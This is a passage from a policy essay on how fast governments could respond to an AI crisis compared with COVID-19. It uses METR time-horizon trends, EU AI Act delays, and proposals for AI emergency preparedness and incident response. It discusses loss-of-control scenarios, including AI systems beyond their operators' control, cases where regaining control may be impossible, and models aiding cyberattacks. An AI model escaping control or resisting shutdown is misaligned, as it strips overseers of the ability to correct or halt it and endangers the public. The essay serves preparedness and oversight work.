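| Loss | Days if officials accept that urgent repairs will break some services | Hours if they accept false alarms, weeks if they want proof | Weeks if they accept wrong payments, months if they check every claim |
| Attention | Long before a visible attack, days after one | Long until the public sees harm, then very short | Long while losses build slowly, weeks after an alarming figure |

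The preparation view and the task view differ most over a system outside its operators' control. If a government got a hosted model shut down within hours without any rehearsed procedure, that would be strong evidence against the preparation view. The task view would be similarly weakened if the shutdown took weeks even though the developer could have done it in minutes.

For job losses, most of the views predict payments within weeks, so quick payments would do little to settle which is right.

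### How much AI could change during a delay

The delay formula also works for trends in AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. During a 12-month lag they would therefore grow by a factor of

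2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 2% |
| California's ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days | 10% |
| The US task force's study | 120 days | 2.1-fold |
| The UN secretary-general's deadline for a global framework | 12 months | 10-fold |
| The EU's postponement of its main high-risk duties | 16 months | 22-fold |

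By this measure, governments have far more time than they had in March 2020. The UK's recognition lag before its first lockdown was seven weeks. In that time, AI time horizons grow by only about 36%, whereas infections doubling every three days would grow more than 80,000-fold. Time horizons would therefore grow little if an incident report took a few extra days, but the delay could matter a great deal if an attack was already spreading.

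Making and applying laws takes much longer. On 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, The National Law Review reported. These requirements will therefore take effect at least three and a half years after the Act was adopted.

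The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction gives growth of between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year. The time horizons were less certain, and one plausible error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

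Tenfold growth in time horizon does not mean tenfold growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

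METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

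Above all, a time horizon measures capability, and harm also depends on factors such as who can use the model and how well other people defend themselves. Mythos could help a criminal break into a bank or help the bank repair the flaw first. A 50% success rate is also enough for some users but not for others. Someone who can attack ten targets, with an independent 50% chance at each, will almost certainly break into at least one (1 − 0.5^10 = 99.9%), but a hospital can't rely on software that fails half the time. Harm could therefore grow faster or slower than the time horizon, and we can't tell which from the formula.

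### Proposals for AI emergency preparedness

Researchers were proposing ways to prepare well before Mythos. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends borrowing from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. Most of the later proposals address one of the three lags.

To shorten the recognition lag, Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what loss of control means and how to detect it. They also recommend tracking computing resources, protecting whistleblowers and considering mandatory incident reports. UKAuthority reported that CLTR called for better incident reporting in 2024, warning that the British technology department might miss a range of AI failures.

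The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen signs of loss of control. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. A shared scale could have helped in March 2020, when Whitty was waiting for the WHO to accept that there was a pandemic. It could also cause delay if officials argued about the level before acting, so each level needs an action attached.

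Decision lag comes mostly from a lack of emergency powers and practice. TIME reported that CLTR wants British officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and want developers to rehearse escalating one. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior US national security officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Such exercises can reveal disagreements about who decides. They would also test how decisions are carried out if officials had to phone a real company, get it to switch off a practice model, and time each step.

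China has gone further in its written plans. It classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning, and a standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy suggests that an untested plan may not help much.

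Delivery is the hardest lag to shorten, because nobody knows how to contain a very capable system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". No emergency power would help with the second kind, so the paper argues for investing immediately in resilience that limits what an AI could attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may keep happening. Backup systems and manual procedures would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could invest in them without predicting which crisis was coming.

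### Slower or faster than in 2020

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the pandemic was a bad sign for a slow AI takeoff, in which advanced AI arrives gradually over years. A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warnings and agree that there is a problem, and governments had similar opportunities with COVID-19. They had experience of SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use the time to build up supplies and testing. In March 2020 some people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

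Governments may respond even more slowly to an AI crisis than they did to COVID-19. Hospitals count deaths, but ministers would have no comparable daily figure to show that an AI system was escaping control. Almost every government wanted the pandemic to end, whereas a government may fear that restricting its own AI companies would help a rival country.

Governments could respond faster to an AI crisis than they did to COVID-19, partly because few companies build the most advanced models. British officials had to sort through offers from more than 15,000 suppliers of protective equipment, but halting the leading models would require calls to perhaps a dozen developers. Governments can also prevent some AI problems by stopping a release, which they could not do with a virus. Many governments took about two months to act in early 2020. That delay was disastrous against COVID-19, but AI time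 horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) grow by only about half in two months. This argument is strongest for problems that develop over years and weakest for an attack that spreads in minutes.

AI could also help officials directly. In 2020 people retyped faxed test results and read thousands of unsuitable offers by hand, work that current models could do quickly. If a share *s* of the response time goes on such work and AI makes it *k* times faster, the total time falls to

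(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of what it was. If paperwork takes 40% of the time and AI does it ten times faster, the response still takes 64% as long. However fast the AI is, it cannot save more than 40%, because the rest is waiting for ministers, lawyers, factories or other governments. In a crisis about AI itself, officials might not trust the tools at all.

Krakovna later thought that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggests that practice helps. If so, smaller AI incidents could prepare governments for larger ones, provided officials study them and change their procedures.

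A binding restriction imposed within days of a serious warning, before many people had suffered harm, would be evidence against the pessimists. The response to Mythos is weak evidence of this kind, because officials acted before an attack but only gave a warning. The optimists would be wrong if officials still took months to act when they had good evidence and only a few companies to deal with. Both sides can use the first New York incident reports in 2027 to measure how quickly companies and officials respond, if the state records when each company noticed the problem, when officials read the report and when anyone acted on it.
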